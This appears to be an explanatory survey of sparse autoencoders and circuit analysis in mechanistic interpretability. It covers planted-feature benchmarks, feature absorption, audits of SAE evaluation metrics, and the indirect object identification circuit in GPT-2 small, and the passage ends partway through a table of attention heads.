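# Testing sparse autoencoders against known circuits and known features

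## What the two methods claim and what counts as ground truth

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside the network. Two of its main methods are dictionary learning and circuit analysis. In dictionary learning, researchers train a second, simpler network to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a long list. In circuit analysis, they pick a task the network can do and interfere with the network's components to find out which ones carry out the task, and how.

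Neither method comes with correct answers to check its results against. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) points out that nobody can compare a learned dictionary directly with the true contents of a language model, since finding those contents is the reason for learning the dictionary. In some cases, though, the answer is known beforehand because someone planted it in the data or wrote it into the weights, because it follows from the rules of a game, or because earlier researchers worked it out by hand. Researchers can then check both methods against the answer and against each other.

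### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Apart from some rescaling, the stream at any layer therefore equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every component so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). That is why it makes sense to ask what one component contributed. At the end, a matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

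Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can read from and adds a weighted mix of their information to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They compute W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the stream at that position and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W₁, together with its σ, is a neuron, and the matching column of W₂ is the vector the neuron adds to the stream when it is active. The activations of neurons, heads and layers are their values on a particular input.

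### Superposition

A typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) offers an explanation. Suppose a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. So a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference seldom does much harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent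 from most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that can be worked out by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both features are present and cancel. With p = 0.05, that happens on one input in 400, and this readout explains about 95% of the variance in each feature. The best *linear* readout explains 50%, however rare the features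 are. A linear test can therefore give a low score to a feature that is almost perfectly recoverable, which matters a good deal when someone uses the test to decide what a network contains.

The evidence for superposition is very strong in toy models, but in large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and a dictionary can return interpretable components where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample. If two features have a neuron each and the space is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions are still at right angles and no information has been lost.

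### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer does hold more features than dimensions, the usual statistical tools for finding directions won't list them, because they return at most one direction per dimension. A 2022 report from the AI company Conjecture, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, drew the conclusion that the search needs an "overcomplete" list, one longer than the number of dimensions, and that sparsity could make such a search possible. The tool it tried was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few parts. In the version that Makelov and colleagues use, an activation a goes through two steps:

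z = ReLU(E(a − c) + b)

â = Dz + c

The encoder E turns the activation into a long list z of nonnegative numbers, most of them zero. Each entry of z is the activation value of one latent, and the matching column of the decoder D is that latent's direction. The reconstruction â is the sum of the directions of the active latents, scaled by their values, plus a constant vector c. Training minimizes

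‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the values in z and so penalizes activity, with λ setting how heavily. What researchers would like to penalize is L0, the plain count of active latents, but a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The sum is a stand-in, and it has side effects. One is that training could cut the penalty for free by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate, which is why the columns usually have a fixed length of 1. Another is that latent values come out too small even so. The TopK variant avoids the penalty altogether: it keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero, and so makes L0 a number that the researcher picks.

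The researcher also picks the number of latents, even when a paper says that a dictionary "found" millions of them. The loss doesn't refer to the network's own features either. Training favors short, accurate descriptions, in the hope that these will use the same parts as the network. Sometimes they clearly don't. In absorption, a latent for a general feature, such as "this word starts with S", doesn't activate on the word "short" because a latent specific to "short" has taken over part of its direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower with one active latent than with two.

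A transcoder keeps the architecture and changes the target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to take the *input* x of an MLP layer and predict that layer's *output* y:

ŷ = D ReLU(Ex + b) + c

with the error ‖y − ŷ‖² in place of ‖a − â‖². The result is a wider, sparser substitute for the MLP layer. Their motive was a practical problem in tracing circuits. An SAE latent is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of an early latent on a later one, passing through an MLP layer, changes from input to input. An analyst ends up with an enormous circuit, or with one that mixes up what holds in general and what holds for a single prompt.

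With transcoders the link between two latents splits neatly. Latent i contributes to a later latent j by way of the residual stream an amount equal to

zᵢ × (Dᵢ · Eⱼ)

where zᵢ is the value of latent i on this input, Dᵢ is the direction it writes, and Eⱼ is the direction that latent j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the input. The product in brackets comes straight from the weights. Shi and colleagues add some necessary cautions: the product describes the transcoder, and describes the original network only as far as the transcoder is a good approximation; it treats attention as constant; and it leaves out the threshold that latent j must pass to become active. (Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, extend the same idea to a whole network.)

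The two kinds of dictionary support different claims. Someone who cites an SAE latent is claiming that its direction is one of the things the layer represents. Someone who cites a transcoder latent is claiming something about a step of computation, roughly "when the input contains this pattern, the layer adds that vector". The second claim is stronger, and the training loss doesn't guarantee it, because two mechanisms can produce the same outputs on all the training data through different steps. A replacement that takes the same steps as the original has mechanistic faithfulness.

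Shi and colleagues arrange such claims on six levels. The lowest is that the activations carry some information about the feature. The second is that a given type of decoder can read the feature accurately, and the third is that the method recovers the feature's actual direction. The fourth is that the reconstruction can be swapped in without changing the network's behavior. The fifth is that editing the feature changes behavior along the claimed pathway. The highest is that the account correctly predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to. Evidence for one level doesn't automatically count for another. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) argue that without ground truth, nobody can tell whether an SAE or transcoder latent is a genuine part of the network or a geometric by-product of the reconstruction.

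### Circuit analysis

Circuit analysts start from a behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, and it became the template for this kind of work. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for the behavior.

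The analyst first needs a measure of how well the network is doing. A common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. A difference of 3 means the network gives the right answer about 20 times the probability of the wrong one. Because the measure is continuous, it can detect components that help a little but don't change the network's answer. The choice of measure affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, the same interventions on MLP layers made the last token of the subject look much more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

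Researchers then intervene on the model's activations, by patching or ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, researchers run it on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" to "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest. Ablation is a cruder method that replaces the activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues preferred the average because later components may depend on a component's usual output, and zero is an arbitrary value that gave them noisy results.

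The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. If an analyst replaces "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will pick out components that distinguish the two people. It will miss any component that encodes that the answer has to be a country, since this is true of both prompts.

The result also depends on the direction of copying. An analyst can copy activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one ("noising") and see what breaks, or copy clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") and see what restores the answer. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose component C needs both A and B to work. Noising either A or B breaks the behavior, so the analyst finds both, while denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only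 one of the two, noising A does nothing because B still works, while denoising A alone restores the behavior. Real networks contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which makes the ablated component look less than a third as important as it is.

Path patching is finer-grained and changes only what a component sends to one chosen recipient. With enough of these results, the analyst can state an algorithm in words and test it. Wang and colleagues set three standards for a circuit. It should be faithful (it does the task about as well as the whole network), complete (it includes everything the network uses for the task) and minimal (it includes nothing irrelevant). Korznikov and colleagues measure the first two as ratios. For faithfulness, they divide the probability of the right answer with only the circuit running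 by the probability in the intact network, and want the result to be near 1. For completeness, they compute the same ratio with the circuit removed, and want it to be near 0. Few circuits do well on all three standards, and Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior.

### Four kinds of ground truth

Artificial data with planted features provide the most complete ground truth. An experimenter draws a set of directions at random, decides how often and how strongly each one appears, adds up those present in each sample, and gives the SAE only the sums. Conjecture's experiment worked this way, with twice as many directions as dimensions, some more frequent than others and some tending to appear together. The experimenter knows every direction and coefficient, so any mismatch is the SAE's error. However, the generator makes features sparse and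 linear, exactly as an SAE assumes, and nobody knows how closely a trained network's activations resemble that. Failure on planted features is therefore more informative than success. The data also contain no circuit to find, because no network computed the vectors.

To create a known computation, researchers can set a network's weights by hand, or write a short program and compile it into the weights of a transformer. They then know every step from input to output and can check a transcoder or a circuit analysis against those steps. However, the program may not be the only correct description of the weights. Designed weights can also be much tidier than anything gradient descent produces, so a method might succeed on them and still fail on a trained network. Korznikov and colleagues object to artificial settings more generally, arguing that such settings don't process natural language and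 that it is unclear what carries over to models that do.

Some tasks provide exact labels for a normally trained network. For example, if a network is given the moves of an Othello or chess game, we can replay them to find what is on each square. But these labels describe the input, and the network doesn't have to represent them. It might solve the task by a shortcut that doesn't need the variable, or it might represent the variable in another form. Shi and colleagues cite language models that represent the days of the week and the months as circles in a two-dimensional subspace. An SAE uses single directions, so it can at best split a circle into pieces. A low score could therefore mean either that the dictionary is bad or that the network lacks the feature.

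The usual remedy is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from the activations. If the probe succeeds where the SAE fails, the activations contained the information. But a linear probe can do badly on a feature stored in superposition, as the two-features-in-one-number example showed. It can also do well on a variable that the network never uses. Linear probes can recover many properties of the input even from networks with random weights.

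The fourth kind of ground truth, circuits established by earlier manual work, is the weakest, but it is the only one that concerns an ordinary language model doing an ordinary language task. These circuits were themselves found with one of the two methods being compared. Wang and colleagues say that their circuit fails the hardest of their own tests, and they studied attention heads but not MLP layers. If an SAE disagrees with a circuit like that, the circuit may be wrong rather than the SAE.

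Makelov and colleagues turn such a circuit into a more useful standard, a supervised dictionary. They take the variables that matter for the task from the circuit, then use labeled prompts to compute a direction for each value of each variable. The direction is the average activation on prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. Before comparing any SAE with this dictionary, they check that its directions can reproduce and control the model's behavior on the task. This check can't establish that people chose the right variables. An SAE that represents the task with different variables might be just as correct and still get a poor score for interpretability. One of their tests therefore measures only how few latents an experimenter must edit to change the model's answer as intended, regardless of what the latents mean.

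### How to score a dictionary

When the true directions are available, the standard score is mean-max cosine similarity. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true direction, find the most similar latent, then average these best matches. Suppose there are three true features in a plane, and an SAE has learned three latents:

| True direction | Latent (1, 0) | Latent (0.6, 0.8) | Latent (−0.8, 0.6) | Best match |
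|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score is (1 + 0.8 + 1) / 3, or about 0.93, which is high even though the SAE has no latent for the feature at (0, 1). The 0.8 comes from matching that feature to its neighbor's latent, and the latent at (−0.8, 0.6), which corresponds to no feature, doesn't affect the score. Requiring a different latent for each feature lowers the average to 0.87. Counting only matches above 0.8 gives two features out of three. All three rules are reasonable but give different results, which is a good reason not to compare recovery figures from studies that use different rules.

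Directions don't show when a latent is active, so researchers measure this by treating the latent as a classifier. Say a feature is present on 100 of 1,000 tokens, and a latent is active on 80 tokens, 72 of which have the feature. Its precision, the share of its activations that are correct, is 72/80 = 0.9. Its recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches, is 72/100 = 0.72. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.8 here. Accuracy is a poor measure because the feature is rare. This latent gets 96.4% of tokens right, but a latent that is never active would still get 90%. Absorption leaves gaps like the 28 missed tokens here, which lower recall while precision stays high.

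In trained language models, where neither directions nor labels are available, people often fall back on explained variance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total squared variation of the activations around their mean. The measure needs no ground truth, but it therefore doesn't test whether the SAE found the right features. If a layer has two independent features, one contributing 19 units of variance and the other 1, an SAE that captures the large one perfectly and misses the small one explains 95% of the variance, even if the network's answer depends entirely on the small one. Conjecture had already noticed in its planted data that with too weak a sparsity penalty, an SAE could reconstruct well and recover the features poorly. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 case from a trained language model in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents on a cluster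 around one high-variance direction, while a variant whose training also took the model's output into account used two. Replacing the activity along that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

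## Artificial activations built from known features

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture trained an SAE on data built from planted features. They weren't sure it would find those features, because some other set of directions might have reconstructed the data just as well. To their slight surprise, with suitable settings the decoder's columns were almost identical to the planted directions. They got this result across an almost tenfold range of the penalty weight λ and with dictionaries up to eight times as long as the true list of features, although longer dictionaries needed a heavier penalty. In 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result and made the code public.

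This was an easy test, with only two features per dimension. Conjecture also wanted a way to recognize a correct dictionary without knowing the true features in advance. Dictionaries can be wrong in many different ways, but any two that have found the true features should agree with each other. They did agree on data with planted features, but on activations from a small six-layer language model, dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected the dictionaries had been trained too little, but nobody could rule out that real activations were a harder case.

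### Thirty-two features per dimension

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the planted case much harder. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. This gave 32 features per dimension, in line with the 32 or more latents per dimension often used on language models. Each sample was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions. In one version of the data, every feature had the same probability of appearing, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ran from about 1 in 16 down to about 1 in 316,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because latents in trained models also have a long tail of rare ones. The features occurred independently. They also gave every SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct number that should be active (20), which nobody can know for a real model.

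The experiment compared TopK with three other architectures. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch instead of on each sample, so the number of latents can vary between samples. JumpReLU sets each latent to zero when it falls below its own threshold. Matryoshka arranges the latents in nested groups and requires each group to rebuild the input by itself, which pushes general features into the smallest group.

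A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200. When frequencies were uneven, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

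A dictionary with three correct directions can account for two thirds of the variance because having many directions to choose from makes up for having the wrong ones. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Twenty well-chosen directions can remove most of the squared length, even if none of them were used to make the vector.

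Frequency matters because a feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. In the uneven data, the most frequent tenth of the features account for about 63% of all occurrences, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE can leave out 1,600 features and still capture almost all of the variance. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a related problem, occlusion, in which stronger features hid weaker ones.

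Interference makes the setting harsher than the ratio of 32 suggests. In 100 dimensions, the 20 features that are present typically leak about half the strength of a real signal into the reading for an absent one, so on any given sample, dozens of the 3,180 absent features look as strong as a present one. Google's open model Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, where even 160 equally strong features in random directions would leak only about a quarter of a signal. Still, TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equal-frequency features were recoverable, so the failures there are due to the other three architectures. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit on every sample, which leaves training less room to find alternative representations.

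### When the loss prefers a wrong dictionary

It is almost certain that some real features imply others and that some tend to occur together, but these data left out both relationships. Either one can give a false dictionary a lower loss than the true one, in which case minimizing the loss more effectively makes the learned dictionary less accurate.

Even with a single feature, a summed penalty shifts the optimum away from the correct value. A commenter on the Conjecture report gave the example of an SAE that must reproduce the number 2, with a loss equal to its squared error plus the size of its guess. The loss (2 − x)² + x is smallest at x = 1.5, so the SAE learns to undershoot. The SAE still learns the right direction in this example, whereas in absorption it gets the direction wrong as well.

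Let p be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and c the direction of a child feature, such as "is the word *short*", where p and c are orthogonal unit vectors. The child never occurs without the parent, so every input that contains either feature is p or p + c. The true dictionary is {p, c}. The alternative is {p, d}, where d = (p + c)/√2.

| | True dictionary {p, c} | Absorbing dictionary {p, d} |
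|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of p | 1 × p | 1 × p |
| Reconstruction of p + c | 1 × p + 1 × c | √2 × d |
| Active latents | 1 or 2 | always 1 |
| Sum of latent values on p + c | 2 | about 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the absorbing one activates fewer latents and has a lower sum of activations, so its sparsity penalty is lower. An ordinary SAE encoder can also implement it. The parent's latent computes ReLU((p − c) · x), which is 1 on p and 0 on p + c. The other latent computes ReLU(√2 c · x), which is 0 on p and √2 on p + c.

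Gradient descent doesn't have to jump from one dictionary to the other. Suppose the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, so that it writes c + δp and the parent's latent supplies the remaining 1 − δ. With decoder columns of length 1, the sum of latent values on p + c is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which is 2 when δ = 0, about 1.62 when δ = 0.5 and about 1.41 when δ = 1. It falls all the way. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption* (2024), proved that the sparsity loss falls in this way for a parent and child, as long as the child ever occurs.

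If 30% of the parent's occurrences include the child, the parent's latent has a recall of only 0.7. Every example on which it fires fits the label "starts with S", so someone who gives it that label has no reason to suspect the missing cases. The usual scores do little to reveal the problem. Explained variance is 100%, and the mean-max cosine is about 0.85 because d still has a cosine of 0.71 with c. TopK has no summed penalty, but its limit on active latents can create a similar incentive, because using one fewer latent for the parent and child leaves one available for another feature.

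The size of that budget also affects what an SAE learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five features at right angles in 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition to undo. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so two were active on average, and one of them, f₀, tended to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. The researchers then started another SAE at the perfect solution, set its L0 to 1.8, and trained it. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a bit of f₀. When f₀ instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents took on a negative bit of it.

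A rough explanation is that a low limit on active latents forces the SAE to leave out f₀ on some inputs where it is present. The latents that are active give some evidence about whether f₀ is present, so the SAE lowers its average error by adding a positive or negative component of f₀ to their directions. Negative components could be everywhere in language, where most topics are unrelated. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

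Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the strength of this incentive in a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 active on average, in 100 dimensions. They trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one built from the true features and held to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the other SAE. With an L0 of 1 or 2, trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE built from the true features, although their latents barely resembled those features. Training with an L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many were still correct, whereas none were correct with an L0 of 5.

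This undermines a standard way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction against L0 and prefer the design with the higher curve. Below the true L0, a perfect dictionary would reconstruct activations less well than an imperfect one.

The same paper offers a way to look for the right L0 when the true features are unknown. If each latent stands for one feature, most latents should be nearly at right angles to any given input, because most features are absent from it. If the latents mix features, more of them will overlap with the input. The researchers therefore look for the L0 that minimizes this overlap. In the artificial data, this was 11, the correct value. In Gemma-2-2B, it coincided with the L0 at which small classifiers trained on a few latents worked best. By this measure, most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

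### A larger benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines all these difficulties in one standard dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children, down to three generations below the root. A child can be present only if its parent is, siblings exclude each other (an animal can't be both a dog and a bird), and a child's strength rises with its parent's. The dataset also includes some random correlation between features. The most frequent features are present with probability 0.4 and the rarest with probability 0.0005, and about 34 are present at once.

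The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is presumably true of SAEs for language models. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page lists scores for an L0 of 25, about how many of the 4,096 most frequent features are present on average. F1 is computed against each latent's closest feature. The matched cosine is the average cosine similarity after pairing latents with features so that no two latents share a feature.

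| Architecture | F1 | Matched cosine | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Standard (summed penalty) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Anyone who saw only the last column would pick Matching Pursuit, which has the worst F1, and would rank Matryoshka next to last.

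Logistic regression probes trained on the same activations reached a mean F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had the advantage of labels, which sparse autoencoders don't use, but their scores show that a linear readout can separate these features, so a failure to recover them needs another explanation.

The advice to match the true L0 also does not always hold. When Decode Research lowered L0 from 25 to 20, the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU rose from 0.73 to about 0.82. It attributes the rise to absorption, because an SAE that merges parent features with their children needs fewer active latents than there are active features. The toy data in *Sparse but Wrong* had no parent and child features, so the best L0 there was the true L0.

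Matching Pursuit does so well on reconstruction because it chooses its latents one at a time, whereas the other architectures compute all latent values in one step. It picks the direction that best fits the input, subtracts that component, and repeats the process on what is left until it has used up its budget. If its first choice is slightly wrong, or overlaps with another feature that is present, the subtraction leaves residue that doesn't correspond to any feature. The next step then looks for a latent that fits this residue and, with thousands of directions available, will usually find one that fits a little.

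To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every architecture except Matching Pursuit, where it rose even as F1 and matched cosine got worse. Matching Pursuit's more sophisticated encoder had more ways to fit the noise, which may help explain why the simple one-step encoder has been so hard to beat.

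The ranking of architectures is less settled than it looks in the table. Korznikov and colleagues tested their own set of four architectures on the same benchmark data, with 20 active latents. Matryoshka came last, almost the reverse of its place in the table, with a mean-max cosine of 0.31, and TopK came first with 0.64. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK. The two studies' scores also aren't comparable, because one averages over all the true features, including any for which the SAE has no latent, and the other averages only over matched pairs. In both studies, explained variance was a poor guide.

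### Whether the standard tests notice

For language models, researchers supplement explained variance with a set of indirect tests, many of which are part of a suite called SAEBench. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them. Three could be rebuilt for the planted features of SynthSAEBench:

- Sparse probing picks the few latents most informative about a concept and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from them.
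- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased classifier, for instance one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to the classifier for one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more this hurts that classifier than the ones for related classes.

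Chanin scored 35 trained SAEs on each test and checked whether SAEs with higher matched cosine scored better. Sparse probing did reasonably well. When the concepts were combinations of features, some of which had no latent of their own, the rank correlation between its scores and matched cosine was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on how many latents the classifier could use. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation.) But sparse probing has trouble separating good SAEs from very good ones, because nearly all of them score above 0.99 on single features once the classifier can use 16 latents.

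TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting of ten removed latents. The correlation was higher, at 0.42, on features that the SAEs were too narrow to cover, where a sound test shouldn't show any relation. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to get worse scores. Chanin also tested SCR on a perfect SAE, with the true directions and activation values. Even at the usual setting, SCR ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the perfect one.

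Both tests also gave implausible results on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents removed, scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either test. The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of a single architecture.

Sparse probing can't detect damage to an SAE's decoder. Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active on the same inputs but wrote another latent's direction. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857. Automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent from examples and another uses the description to predict when it is active, stayed at 0.790. Neither test uses the decoder. SCR and TPP both fell to about zero, so these two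 tests do detect this kind of damage, although they track the truth badly. RAVEL, a test of causal editing, dropped from 0.70 to 0.29. It swaps latent values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while its other facts about Paris stay the same. Planted data can't validate RAVEL or automated interpretability, because those tests need a real language model or real text.

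Korznikov and colleagues attacked the same tests from another side. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with one part stuck at random values. In one baseline, the decoder directions were random and never changed. In another, they could change, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's directions were random and training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

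| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the one whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.88. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had randomized the language model itself in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Their SAE quality scores were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, so a good score can't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned.

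The claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs relies on picking the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches them on every test. The trained SAEs' lead was statistically significant in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and on RAVEL. The baselines are also only partly random, because training adapts the free parameters to the constrained ones. When Chanin randomized both encoder and decoder and kept L0 the same, the RAVEL score fell to 0.29, far below the trained SAE's.

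Requiring the decoder to stay near its random start is an especially loose constraint. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature is practically zero. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The latents can therefore still learn a lot, so their good scores don't show that learned directions are unnecessary. The scores do show that the tests can't distinguish a latent that points at a feature from one that is only partly aligned with it.

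### How much planted data can show

Doubts about how closely real activations resemble artificial ones go back to 2022, when Conjecture's language-model results did not look like its toy results. Possible explanations are that a feature might be a spread of directions rather than a single one, or that real activations might contain noise that no dictionary can explain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that some features may occupy curved surfaces, that nobody knows how much hierarchy or correlation to build into artificial activations, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought of.

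They reply that failure under ideal conditions still counts as evidence. The planted features are linear by construction, so the SAEs' failure to recover them can't be blamed on nonlinear features, as failures on language models often are. The fault must lie at least partly with the architectures and the training. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including Matryoshka's good probing scores despite poor reconstruction, and the gap between SAE latents and supervised probes.

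The reply is right about the assumption of linearity, but planted data can be harder than real data in other ways. The 100-dimensional experiment probably has more interference than a language model of ordinary width. Random directions are also a pessimistic choice, because a trained network can arrange its features to reduce interference, as Elhage and colleagues' toy network did by placing them in a pentagon. The benchmark gives an SAE a quarter as many latents as there are features, which by itself encourages mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem to solve, since SAEs on language models also have fewer latents than features. Using a language model whose own neurons are sparse enough to serve as ground truth avoids some of these choices, because training sets the features' directions and frequencies.

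TopK's success on the equally frequent features didn't carry over to a language model. When Korznikov and colleagues trained it on Gemma-2-2B, its half-random versions were competitive with the fully trained one, as with the other architectures. They concluded that TopK's earlier advantage came from the simplified setup.

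## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

No language model comes with a list of its true features, but researchers understand one behavior of GPT-2 small well enough to write such a list for it. When the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", it continues with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues analyzed how the model does this by hand and called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They call the repeated name S, for subject, and the other name IO, for indirect object. On 100,000 such sentences with varying names, places and objects, GPT-2 small gave IO a higher logit than S 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56 logits.

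### The circuit

The model seems to find the repeated name, reduce attention to it, and copy the other name. Wang and colleagues attribute this behavior to 26 attention heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
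| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and record the same thing |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, fetch this record and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
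| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
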